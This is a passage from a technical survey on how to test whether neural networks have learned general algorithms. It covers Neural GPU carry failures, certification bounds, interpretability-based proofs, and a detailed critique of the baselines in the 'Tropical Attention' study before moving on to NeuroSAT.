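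The value shift should keep the length fixed, so that only the numbers are unfamiliar. In the example, multiplying by 10 exposes the rule because the constant 2 only works for single digits. A network with a separate learned vector for each number will almost certainly fail on unseen numbers, but this failure reveals more about how it represents numbers than about its procedure. A pass shows that the network uses the numbers' sizes or digits and doesn't just recognise familiar values.

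Invariance tests change an instance in a way that must not change the answer. Reordering a list doesn't affect whether it has a perfect partition. Adding a constant to every number doesn't change which one is the second smallest, and moving all the points of a set by the same amount leaves the same ones on the hull. Which changes are valid depends on the problem, since adding a constant $c$ to every number in a 3SUM list raises every sum of three by $3c$ and can change the answer. The changed numbers should ideally stay within the training range, because otherwise the test also tests the effect of a value shift.

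These tests don't require labels, so they are useful for NP-hard instances too large for any solver. If a network outputs yes for a list and no for the same list in another order, at least one answer is wrong. But passing the tests is weak evidence that the network learned a general algorithm. The rule in the example passes both the reordering and added-constant tests, and a network that always outputs yes passes every invariance test for a decision problem.

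Structured inputs have a pattern that random generators almost never produce. For selection, the numbers could be sorted, consecutive or nearly equal. For 3SUM, the closest triple could miss a sum of zero by one, and for partition, one number could be larger than all the others together. For convex hull, the points could all lie on a circle, so that every point is a corner. Researchers have also searched for such inputs automatically, for instance in satisfiability and tour problems. A failure on a structured input of the training length and range is clear evidence against a general algorithm, because unfamiliar sizes or numbers can't explain it.

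The last test is to run every instance of some small size. There are 100,000 lists of five digits, which a computer can check in seconds. There are 100 million lists of eight digits, but if the network's design makes it ignore input order, checking one ordering of each list is enough, which reduces the number to 24,310. Unlike the other tests, this one can prove that the network is correct for that size and range of values, but it doesn't cover larger instances.

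### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU is the standard example of why it is risky to rely on random tests. It writes the digits of its input into a grid of vectors and repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. An input of length $n$ gets $n$ rounds of updates, so longer inputs get more computation. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The training data contained only problems and answers, and the numbers became longer as the network improved.

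The best Neural GPU networks answered every test correctly, including sums and products of 2,000-bit numbers, 100 times as long as those in training. A recurrent network with attention was also perfect on 20-bit addition, but scored 73 percent at 25 bits and zero at 100. Neural GPUs also learned to sort strings of zeros and ones, and made no errors on strings of up to about 4,000 symbols. However, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks with different settings for each result, and usually only a few of them worked on 2,000-bit numbers.

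Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained more Neural GPUs and tested them on harder inputs. On much longer random sums, successful networks were right more than 99 percent of the time. But they typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 bits, as it does when 1 is added to a long row of ones. In a random binary sum, a carry passes through each position with probability one half, so it passes through $k$ positions in a row with probability $2^{-k}$. Even with 2,000-bit numbers, only about one random sum in 2,000 contains a carry that passes through 20 or more positions, so a network could get all of these wrong and still score 99.95 percent.

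Long carries are even rarer in decimal addition, where a carry passes through a random position only one time in ten. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal networks that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how long a carry had to be before each network was wrong more than half the time. For 94 percent of them, the limit was between seven and nine digits. Another 5.5 percent reached at least 33 digits, and the best got to 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could handle 1,000 digits would take about 200 million training runs.

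Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the training length. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

Multiplication networks had the same trouble with carries, and also failed on some very easy problems. One network made errors on less than 1 percent of random 100-digit products and answered 2 × 2 correctly, but got 2 × 2 wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Different networks failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks can remove these errors, but it can't fix the long carries because all the networks failed on those. This suggests that the errors on padded digits came from chance differences between training runs, and that training had not reliably taught the networks to handle long carries.

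Later work improved the design but did not necessarily remove this weakness. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, report that all their trained networks had an error rate below 1 percent on inputs 100 times longer than those used in training. If the test numbers were random, a network could meet that standard and still fail on every long carry. Papazov and colleagues took the warning into account by testing their arithmetic controllers on both random numbers and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 999…9 and 111…1.

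### What a finite test can establish

If a network is wrong on a share $p$ of the instances in some distribution, the probability that it gets $N$ independent instances right is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If the error rate $p$ is $3/N$, the probability of seeing no errors in $N$ tests is about 5 percent. After $N$ tests without an error, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about $3/N$. With 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03 percent.

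The bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from, and it assumes that nobody used the same tests to choose the network. If someone trains 729 networks and keeps one that passes, the bound rises to about $9.6/N$, because any of them could have passed by luck.

Gold proved in 1967 that no single algorithm can learn every computable function from input-output pairs, however many it receives. In his setting, the algorithm receives the values of an unknown function one at a time, in a sequence that eventually covers every input, and guesses a program after each value. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program. Papazov and colleagues note that the result still holds when the algorithm can choose which inputs to ask about.

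For any given learner, the proof builds a function that the learner fails to learn. The function is 0 until the learner guesses a program that outputs 0 for the next input. The function then takes the value 1 at that input, which makes the guess wrong, and returns to 0 until the learner makes another such guess. A learner that succeeds on every computable function must keep making these guesses, because otherwise it would fail on the function that stays at 0 from then on. The resulting function is computable, since a program can calculate it by running the learner, but the learner's guesses are wrong infinitely often.

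The theorem leaves open whether a network can learn selection or 3SUM from answers, because it is about one learner that must handle every computable function. For a single known target such as sorting, a learner that ignores the data and always guesses merge sort succeeds immediately. Learners also exist for large classes, such as all functions that polynomial-time programs can compute. One such learner lists the programs with explicit time limits and always guesses the first one that fits the data so far. But even when a learner has settled on the right program, the examples can't confirm that it is right, because other programs also fit any finite set of examples.

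### Choosing examples that expose every wrong network

A tester who knows the target function can choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many examples it takes to rule out every wrong function in some class of candidates. They call a set of labelled examples that does this a certificate.

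They considered circuits of threshold gates. For any function of $n$ bits that a circuit with $s$ gates and a depth of at least two can compute, they allowed the candidates one more gate. The extra gate can detect a single input and force the wrong answer there without changing any other answer. There are $2^n$ such candidates, each wrong on a different input, so an example can rule out only one of them and a certificate must include every input. Without the extra gate, a polynomial number of examples would be enough for some of these functions. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved a similar result for transformers, where the candidates need one more attention head and six more coordinates in each element's vector.

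Accepting a small share of errors makes the task much easier. Polynomially many well-chosen examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 1 percent, but with $2^n$ inputs, that still allows exponentially many mistakes.

The theorem covers every function in the class, including ones that training might never produce, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also examined trained networks. They trained transformers to recognise whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, giving them carries and partial sums as hints as well as the answers. They accepted a network only if it made no errors on two fixed checks of up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each. Each pair came with its correct sum and every version of that sum with one bit flipped. They then tested 150 accepted networks at each size on held-out pairs.

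| Bits per number | Test instances | Networks with errors | Median errors per faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks were wrong on the same test instance. Ten instances could expose all of them, but only someone who already knew the errors could choose those instances. A tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 instances, almost the whole test set, for a 95 percent chance of catching every faulty network, mainly because at least one network made only one error.

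These results agree with the $3/N$ bound. The validation check at 10 bits contained 240,000 instances, which gives a bound of about one error in 80,000 if we treat instances from the same pair as independent. The worst network made 29 errors, or about one in 108,000. Most networks were also far from the theorem's worst case, since 106 of the 150 at 12 bits made no errors on 58.7 million instances.

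At 12 bits, the errors were also concentrated in two kinds of instances: correct sums and sums with one of the three highest bits flipped. These made up 29 percent of the test set but 80 percent of the instances that at least one network misclassified. The highest bits depend on the longest carries, so this may be a milder form of the Neural GPU's problem. It also suggests that structured tests find errors faster than random ones, although one faulty network made no errors on these instances.

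### Looking at the weights

Since a network's weights determine its output on every input, analysing them can reveal failures that no test has found. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) describes a one-layer transformer that learned to sort sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet. It spread its attention almost evenly over the input, as it would need to in order to count how often each symbol occurs. Each position can then work out its output from the counts. This algorithm is bucket sort, which is correct but has no bucket for a symbol outside the alphabet. The analysis therefore predicts that the network would fail a value shift.

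Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, analysed a different mechanism in more detail. Their transformer had one layer with two attention heads and no feed-forward part. It sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 50 by writing them out one at a time, and it could see its earlier output at each step. A head attended most to the next number in the list larger than the one just written, and copied it. The two heads usually divided the number range between them, each copying numbers from its own parts.

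This mechanism was reliable only for the gaps between neighbouring numbers that were common in training. The average gap was about 4.7. For some rare combinations with large gaps, the network's average loss was around 0.6, compared with less than 0.04 for the common ones. In two regions of the attention matrix that training had barely used, the head on average gave more attention to larger numbers, which was the wrong direction. Lists with a large gap in the middle, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, would therefore test this weakness. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network on lists with an average gap of 2.2, the two heads ended up with different roles, and the loss on lists with ordinary gaps was considerably higher.

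Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further by using such an analysis to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer, to return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to test them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent, so a typical network was close to perfect but still gave the wrong answer for some lists.

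The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is smaller by one, and copies what it attends to. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on position, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Knowing the mechanism lets us predict where it would fail. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53 percent of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s combined. If the same head could read a list with one 50 and twenty 49s, the 50 would get about 15 percent, and the network would probably answer 49. The head computes a weighted average that is close to the maximum for short lists, so it doesn't implement a general algorithm for finding the maximum.

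The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every list. One uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages. It checks only lists containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. If the network is right on every such list that can be formed from a longer list's numbers, it must also be right on the longer list. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the number range, regardless of list length. Another proof needs even less computation. It treats the attention scores as depending almost entirely on the size of each number, and assumes the worst case for the rest of each score.

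| Method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9 |
| Check the simpler lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 |
| Also approximate the attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5 |

The guarantee becomes weaker because the explanation leaves out small, irregular terms in the weights. In practice these terms mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each weight matrix separately, the possible errors multiplied and the guarantee became worthless. They expect this to be a major difficulty in larger networks, where errors can accumulate through more layers.

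Complete explanations are difficult even for much smaller networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, described in its *AlgZoo*. Some of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and its attempt to explain one with 432 failed. A network with 10 weights that only has to find the smaller of two numbers is wrong on about one random input in 13,000.

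In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes the more modest goal of estimating such networks' loss from their weights alone, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This can still be surprisingly difficult.

Formal verification, another option, searches a limited set of inputs for a counterexample and can prove that there is none. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applied it to transformers whose restricted design lets a program convert them into readable Python code. Across nine algorithmic tasks, the paper compared the accuracy of single output symbols, the accuracy of complete answers, and formal correctness. Even a perfect score for complete answers on a random test set didn't guarantee a correct program, but verification required so much computation that the proofs were limited to small sets of inputs.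 *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes similar checks for parts of a network. One is whether the output stays the same under every irrelevant change to the inputs in a limited set, which would turn an invariance test into a proof for that set. The proofs for Papazov and colleagues' extracted controllers cover inputs of every length, but only because the researchers had first reduced each network to a small finite machine.

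### A rule entry missing from the training labels

Some researchers argue that transformers can only interpolate, meaning that they predict new cases from similar ones in the training data. If so, a network could pass many of these tests without having learned a procedure, and it would be hard to see how training could produce one. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested this claim with a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value is the parity of its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and removed its result from the training loss wherever it occurred.

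Interpolation gives the wrong answer here because changing any one of the three cells flips the parity, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite result. Gray proved that several standard methods, including nearest-neighbour prediction, must get the missing pattern wrong.

Training still provided indirect information about the missing result. The two-layer transformer predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors at later steps in cells that counted towards the loss. A set of linear equations determines the missing result completely when there are two steps of data, but not when there is only one.

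After 50 passes over the data, 8 of 80 training runs had recovered the missing result. Gray then trained for 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. An analysis of the outputs of two networks that were right every time confirmed that they computed the parity of all three cells. In a related experiment with a larger rule, networks that predicted only one step did no better than a constant guess on the hidden patterns.

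This is good evidence against the claim that transformers can only interpolate. But the network recovered only one entry in a table of eight, and the rest of the training data already implied its value. The training targets also included the correct values at every step, except where the hidden pattern occurred, which gave the network more information than final answers alone would. The row always had 101 cells, so the experiment didn't test whether the network could apply the rule at other lengths.

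## One study of selection, 3SUM, partition and convex hulls in detail

*Tropical Attention* trains the same network on more of these problems than most studies do. Its appendix lists the ranges of the numbers in its data, so readers can calculate what trivial rules would have scored on each test.

Hashemi and colleagues used a small transformer with one layer, two attention heads and a width of 64. For each of eleven problems, they trained three versions from scratch that differed only in their attention. One used ordinary softmax, one used softmax with an adaptive temperature, and one used max-plus attention, which takes maxima instead of weighted averages. Each training set contained 100,000 instances with final answers and no hints, and almost every instance had a size of eight. They trained each version for 100 passes over the data, or 1,000 for partition and bin packing. With large batches,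 training took about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

They then tested the networks in three ways. The length-shift test used lists of 64 numbers from the training range (16 nodes for the two graph problems). The value-shift test kept the lists at eight numbers but drew them from a new range. The last test, which the paper calls an adversarial attack, changed each number with probability one half, using a random integer. The table gives the scores for softmax, adaptive softmax and max-plus attention, in that order. Higher scores are better except for partition, where the score is the mean squared error.

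| Problem | Length shift | Value shift | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (%) | 3 / 17 / 68 | 0 / 0 / 44 | 18 / 22 / 50 |
| 3SUM (%) | 81 / 80 / 82 | 28 / 30 / 25 | 60 / 62 / 66 |
| Subset sum (%) | 18 / 30 / 80 | 30 / 38 / 72 | 2 / 3 / 85 |
| Convex hull (%) | 45 / 49 / 95 | 21 / 21 / 34 | 92 / 93 / 98 |
| Partition (error) | 13.5 / 4.2 / 0.25 | 34.5 / 5.4 / 5.8 | 13.3 / 2.8 / 0.28 |

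Max-plus attention scored best in 29 of the 33 comparisons across all eleven problems. This is a strong result for a comparison between attention mechanisms, but it doesn't show that any of the networks learned an algorithm.

The percentages are F1 scores. If a network makes $t$ correct marks, $a$ wrong marks and $b$ omissions, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + a + b}.$$

For yes-or-no problems, the version of F1 named in the paper can also mean plain accuracy. The subset sum scores of 2 and 3 percent suggest that it doesn't here, since random guessing would be right half the time. The scores make more sense if only "yes" answers count as marks and the networks almost always answered no.

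The paper doesn't include trivial baselines, so the ones below are independent calculations from its published ranges. They assume that the generator draws integers uniformly and doesn't balance the labels, since the paper describes no balancing.

### Partition and subset sum

The partition networks had to predict the smallest possible difference between the two groups. With 64 numbers from 1 to 10, this difference is almost certainly 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. Half of the totals are odd. A network that answers 0.5 for every list is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. The max-plus network scored exactly this. Checking whether the total is odd would have reduced the error to practically zero.

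The training lists had nearly the same weakness. Eight numbers from 1 to 10 with an even total have about six perfect splits on average, so most training labels were also 0 or 1. The network in effect had to learn parity, which gradient descent often fails to do. A network that can't distinguish odd totals from even ones minimizes its squared error by outputting 0.5.

The softmax networks did much worse than this constant. Their typical errors on long lists were 3.7 for ordinary softmax and 2.0 for the adaptive version, although the right answer was always 0 or 1. Their outputs evidently drifted as the lists grew, while the max-plus network's output remained stable. This stability is an advantage, but a network can have it without comparing any splits.

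The value shift, with eight numbers from 11 to 100, is harder because many lists have no perfect split. By the random-walk approximation used earlier for perfect partitions, always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 4.6. The approximation is crude for such short lists, but the best two networks, with errors of 5.4 and 5.8, probably did no better than that constant answer.

In subset sum, the numbers ranged from −5 to 5 and the target from 1 to 10. A list of 64 such numbers has about 29 positive ones, which add up to about 87, so some of them almost always add up to the target. Always answering yes would therefore give an F1 score close to 100 percent. The max-plus network's F1 score was 80 percent, so if every label was yes, it answered yes for only two thirds of the lists.

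This is more surprising because "yes" was already the usual answer in training, where roughly 80 to 85 percent of lists of eight contain a subset with the right sum. The softmax networks must have answered "no" more often as the lists grew, even though adding numbers to a list can only create new solutions. On the value shift, with numbers from −20 to 20, about 90 percent of the labels would be "yes" if the targets stayed between 1 and 10. The max-plus network scored 72 percent on this test.

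### 3SUM

For 3SUM, the numbers ran from −20 to 20, and the task was to decide whether any three added up to a target between −75 and 75. Any three of these numbers add up to between −60 and 60, and with 64 numbers, almost every sum between about −57 and 57 occurs. Answering yes only when the target is in that range would therefore nearly always be right, without using the list.

A rule that always answers yes would be right about 77 percent of the time. Its F1 score would be about 87 percent, because it would find every yes. The three networks scored 80 to 82 percent, which is slightly better than this rule if the paper reported accuracy and somewhat worse if it reported F1.

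The networks had still adapted somehow to the longer lists. In lists of eight, only about a quarter of the labels would be yes, and a network that used only the target would do best by answering yes when the target was within about 20 of zero. That rule would score only about 50 percent F1 on lists of 64, so the networks' scores suggest that they used the numbers as well as the target. But all three did so about equally well, which means the max-plus operations didn't help much. On the value shift, where matches become rare, the max-plus network scored lowest.

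### Selection

The selection networks had to mark every position that held the $k$-th smallest number. Hashemi and colleagues kept $k$ fixed but don't give its value, and the value matters a lot.

The numbers ran from 1 to 10, so a list of 64 contains each value about six times. The $k$-th smallest number is 1 if the list has at least $k$ ones, which has a probability of 99 percent for $k = 2$, 89 percent for $k = 4$ and 31 percent for $k = 8$. When $k$ is at most 4, a network could therefore score around 90 percent or more on these long lists by marking the minimum, or by marking every 1, compared with 68 percent for the max-plus network. The test was more demanding for $k = 8$, because the eighth smallest number is the maximum of a training list but usually a 1 or a 2 in a test list.

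Hashemi and colleagues also show attention maps for lists of up to 1,024 numbers. The softmax heads' attention spreads out as the lists grow, while the max-plus head's attention stays sharp. This is good evidence that max-plus attention avoids dilution, but weaker evidence for selection, because a list of 1,024 numbers contains about a hundred 1s, so the $k$-th smallest number is practically always the minimum for any $k$ up to 8.

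The value shift avoids this problem, since the lists again have eight numbers. The new range was 11 to 21, so the test is almost the same as adding 10 to every number in a training list. That doesn't change which position holds the $k$-th smallest, and a procedure based on comparisons would be unaffected. The max-plus network scored 44 percent, and both softmax networks scored zero. Marking every position would score about a third, because values repeat and two of the eight positions are often correct.

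The drop likely occurs because the max-plus layer works with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The shift changes 1 and 2 into 11 and 12, which reduces the gap between their logarithms from 0.69 to 0.09. If the rest of the network learned to detect gaps of a certain size, it would miss the smaller ones. Multiplying every number by the same factor would have been an easier test for this design, because it leaves the gaps between logarithms unchanged. However, the layer that first encodes the numbers may also add constants, which would change the ratios.

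### Convex hulls

The hull result is harder to explain away. For $n$ points drawn uniformly from a square, a formula that Rényi and Sulanke published in 1963 gives the approximate number of hull corners:

$$E_n \approx \frac{8}{3}\big(\ln n + \gamma - \ln 2\big),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. For 8 points, this gives 5.2 corners, or 65 percent of the points. For 64 points, it gives 10.8 corners, or 17 percent. (If the coordinates were integers from 0 to 10, some points would coincide or lie on a line, which would change these shares somewhat.)

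Corners are therefore the majority in training and a small minority in the length test. At length 64, a network that marked every point would have an F1 score of about 29 percent, and one that marked none would score zero, though it would label 83 percent of points correctly. The max-plus network scored 95 percent, well above both rules however the score is defined. The softmax networks scored 45 and 49 percent, which is also better than marking every point, but by much less.

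An F1 score of 95 percent on hulls with about 11 corners means roughly one wrong point per list. If the errors were independent, about a third of the hulls would be completely right. The paper doesn't report exact-match accuracy, so the true share could be quite different.

Max-plus attention seems well suited to this problem. A point is a corner if it is the farthest point in some direction, and finding the greatest distance in a given direction takes a single maximum. The layer has 64 output coordinates, so it could do this for up to 64 directions at once. The small feed-forward network at each point could then check whether that point reaches one of the maxima. Hashemi and colleagues didn't investigate whether their network works this way. If it does, it would miss blunt corners, which are farthest only in a narrow range of directions. Larger point sets have more of these corners.

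In the value-shift test, the max-plus network scored just 34 percent on sets of eight points, the same size as in training. Marking every point as a corner would have scored about 79 percent. The coordinates ran from 0 to 10 in training and from 11 to 21 in the test. If the test followed these ranges, it only moved the points by 11 in each direction, which doesn't change which ones are corners.

The layer's first step may explain this. To find the leftmost points, the network needs a quantity that grows as $x$ gets smaller, such as $10 - x$, which is never negative on the training range but is negative for every $x$ from 11 to 21. The layer replaces negative quantities with minus infinity before it takes any maximum, so the information about which point is farthest left would be lost. Whatever the cause, the network worked for many more points than it was trained on, but only in one part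 of the plane.

*Divide and Conquer Networks* (2016) describes an earlier attempt at convex hulls that builds in the structure of a classical algorithm. The model splits the points into two groups, finds the hull of each group by the same method, and merges the two hulls. Points inside either hull can't be corners of the final hull, so the model drops them before the merge. By the Rényi–Sulanke formula, the hulls of two groups of 250 random points have about 29 corners in total, so merging them is a much smaller task than finding the hull of all 500 points. This could help with longer inputs, because the merging network never handles all the points at once.

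The conventional version of this algorithm finds a median at each split to keep the groups balanced, so the total work is proportional to $n \log n$. The splits in *Divide and Conquer Networks* weren't optimal, which reduced accuracy, but the model still produced the correct hull in most cases. As in Xu and colleagues' network for subset sum, much of the algorithm was built into the design, so the result is weaker evidence about what an ordinary network can learn from answers alone.

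### How the labels were made

The labels and inputs in the max-plus study also affect what the scores mean. In six of the eleven problems, including 3SUM, partition and subset sum, the input lists are already sorted. Sorting is the first step of the textbook algorithm for 3SUM, so the network doesn't have to learn that step, at least if it can tell the positions in the list apart.

The task in bin packing is to fit items into as few bins of a given capacity as possible, but the labels come from a heuristic called first-fit decreasing. It takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each one into the first bin with enough room. Suppose the capacity is 10 and the sizes are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The heuristic puts the two 4s together, then three of the 3s, and needs a third bin for the last 3. Two bins are enough, with a 4 and two 3s in each, but a network that found this packing would be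 marked wrong. A perfect score would show only that a network had learned the heuristic, which runs in polynomial time.

A more serious problem is that the robustness test made only random changes to the inputs, while the paper defines robustness as performance under the worst change an attacker could make within some limit. Random changes are usually much less damaging. It is also unclear whether the generator recomputed the labels after changing the numbers. For seven of the problems, including partition and subset sum, the appendix describes computing labels from clean data and then changing the inputs.

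If the old labels stayed in place, the test would penalise correct answers. The list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 can be split into two groups with equal sums, so its label is 0. Adding 30 to the 8, a change within the published range for partition, makes it 38. The other numbers add up to 22, so the smallest possible difference is now 16. If the label were still 0, the correct answer would have a squared error of 256, while a network that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

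The scores suggest that the partition labels were old. On partition, the max-plus network had an error of 0.28, about what a constant answer of 0.5 would get with the old labels. With new labels, the larger numbers would leave more lists without a perfect split, and the error of that constant answer would rise to around 0.4 or more. The score of 85 percent on subset sum is also below the 90 percent or so that always answering yes would get with the old labels.

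Convex hull was probably different in that the generator recomputed the labels after moving the points. The test moved many points by up to half the width of the square, which must often have changed which ones were corners, and a network that saw only the moved points could hardly have scored 98 percent against the original labels. Convex hull is also one of the four problems for which the appendix doesn't mention clean data. If the labels were recomputed, 98 percent is a good score, and it shows that the network can cope with some coordinates outside the training range, as long as the whole set hasn't moved.

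### The other problems

The remaining results under the length shift are just as mixed. The table's last column gives the approximate squared error of the best constant answer, again calculated from the published ranges.

| Problem | Softmax | Adaptive | Max-plus | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin change | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bin packing | 136.50 | 129.82 | 95.36 | 50 |
| Knapsack | 41 | 37 | 24 | 190 |
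| Fractional knapsack | 125 | 118 | 117 | 190 |

In coin change, the network has to predict the smallest number of coins that add up to a target. The coins are worth 1 to 10 and the targets run from 10 to 20. With 64 coins, nearly every value is available, so the answer is 1 for a target of 10 and almost always 2 for the other targets. Always predicting a constant slightly below 2 gives less than half the error of the max-plus network.

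In bin packing, the average answer rises from about 3 bins in training to about 20 in the test. The networks must have raised their predictions somewhat, because answering 3 every time would give an error above 300. But even the best network was typically off by almost 10 bins, while dividing the total item size by the bin capacity and rounding up would be close to right on most lists.

The knapsack results look better. With 64 items and capacities from 10 to 20, the best value varies between lists with a standard deviation of about 14. The max-plus network's typical error was about 5, so its predictions were fairly close to the right answer on lists eight times as long as those in training. The softmax networks did almost as well, with typical errors just above 6.

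The result for fractional knapsack makes this harder to interpret. This version allows a fraction of an item to be packed, but its answers for long lists are nearly the same as those for ordinary knapsack, because only the last item packed is split. The value, weight and capacity ranges are also the same. Yet the max-plus network's error was 117 on fractional knapsack and 24 on ordinary knapsack. Either the two experiments differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, or the results depend heavily on the training run. The tables give a single number for each experiment with no measure of spread, so a gap like that between 24 and 37 could be due to chance.

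The range table gives 0.001 as the probability of an edge in training for the graph problem in which the network has to decide which pairs of nodes are connected. About 95 percent of graphs with eight nodes would then have no edges, and a network could learn very little about connectivity from them. The 0.001 may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the 71 percent score on larger graphs measures something close to recognising an empty graph. For the other graph problem, shortest paths, the baseline depends on how many edges the graphs had, but the table gives only the range of the edge weights.

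### The network and the theorem

The theorem that max-plus attention can run dynamic programs requires one head per state and one layer per step. For partition with eight numbers up to 10, that is 729 heads in each of eight layers. For 64 such numbers, it is 41,665 heads in each of 64 layers. The trained network had two heads in one layer.

Hashemi and colleagues also state a theorem about a single layer that covers any function that is the maximum of several sums. The layer needs one head for each sum. For example, finding the largest total of any two numbers in a list of eight takes 28 heads, because there are 28 pairs to compare. The proof also uses an extra head to read the other heads' results, which seems to require a second layer, since heads in the same layer work in parallel.

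These sizes are sufficient, but a smaller network might still solve some of the problems. The theorems also don't make full use of the 32 coordinates that each head produces, each with its own maximum. But the theorems can't explain the experimental results, because they apply to much larger networks than the experiments used.

In their conference slides, Hashemi and colleagues suggest that a shallow network is enough because it can use the transitive closure of the dynamic program, a table of the best total weight of any path between each pair of states. A single max-plus step with this table gives the answer. For partition, however, a network would have to compute a new table for every list, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

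The description of how the network handles longer lists also has a gap. The layer subtracts a learned quantity from the logarithms, and in the first version of the paper this quantity has one entry per list position. A network trained on eight numbers would have no learned entries for the other 56 positions in the length test. The experiments must have used another arrangement, such as one value for all positions.

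### Later versions

The study appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 with several changes. In their code repository, Hashemi and colleagues describe partition as a yes-or-no problem, where the network decides whether a perfect split exists. Knapsack, bin packing and coin change are also classification problems there, so their scores aren't comparable with the errors in the first version.

The new form of partition may not be a better test. If the lists still have 64 numbers from 1 to 10, the label again depends almost entirely on whether the total is even. If the generator also keeps only even totals, a model that always answers yes will be right almost every time. A score on this problem means little unless we know the share of yes labels at the test length.

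In the abstract of the published version, Hashemi and colleagues call the third test a test of robustness to noise, which fits the experiment better than "adversarial attack". They also add a comparison with recurrent attention, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and report that max-plus attention is much faster and needs fewer parameters.

Earlier work had already extended neural algorithmic reasoning to NP-hard problems, so the abstract isn't quite right to present this study as the first to do so. He and Vitercik trained networks for vertex cover, and they cite 2023 work by Georgiev and colleagues, who trained a graph network on polynomial-time algorithms and then transferred it to NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem. Xu and colleagues had trained networks on subset sum in 2019. The new study covers more NP-hard problems, but in most cases the numbers are small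 enough to solve the problems quickly with a table.

### How much the networks learned

Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the length and value tests, and especially from selection, that the max-plus networks learned the underlying structure of the algorithms rather than the particular data they were trained on. They also cite knapsack, where the attention pattern stays the same as the lists grow.

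The paper describes success on the value shift as the clearest evidence, for arithmetic and dynamic programming problems, that a network has learned a rule and not a lookup table. But the max-plus networks scored only 44 percent on selection, 34 percent on convex hull and 25 percent on 3SUM under that shift. The selection and hull scores are especially strong evidence against a learned rule, because the shift barely changed those problems. On partition and subset sum, the networks did no better than a constant answer under either the length or the value shift.

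The case for max-plus attention as a better component is much stronger. The three versions had the same size and training data, and the max-plus version was best under the length shift on all eleven problems. The attention maps support the proposed explanation that taking a maximum avoids the dilution that affects softmax on long lists. On convex hull, the gap between 49 and 95 percent is too large for either constant rule to explain, and probably too large to be chance. A sensible next test of whether the hull network has a general procedure would be to train it on point sets from many parts of the plane, then count how many complete hulls it gets right on much larger sets.

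## Networks trained on satisfiability, Sudoku and tours

The partition and subset sum lists in the max-plus study contained numbers small enough that a table of sums solves the problems quickly. Other researchers have trained networks on NP-hard problems that have no such easy method, mainly satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem and Sudoku.

### A satisfiability solver trained on one bit per formula

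Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a graph network called NeuroSAT to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true. The label for each formula was a single yes or no, so the network never saw a satisfying assignment. *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (Tavares, Avelar and colleagues, 2020) found that small networks learn almost perfectly to check assignments for one fixed formula, which is a much easier task.

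The generator produced formulas in pairs. It added random clauses one at a time, running a conventional solver after each, until the formula became unsatisfiable. It then made a second formula by negating one literal in the last clause. For example, "x or y" and "not x" both hold only if x is false and y is true, so adding the clause "not y" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Changing that clause to "y" makes it satisfiable again. The second formula is always satisfiable because any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, so negating one of them makes the clause true.

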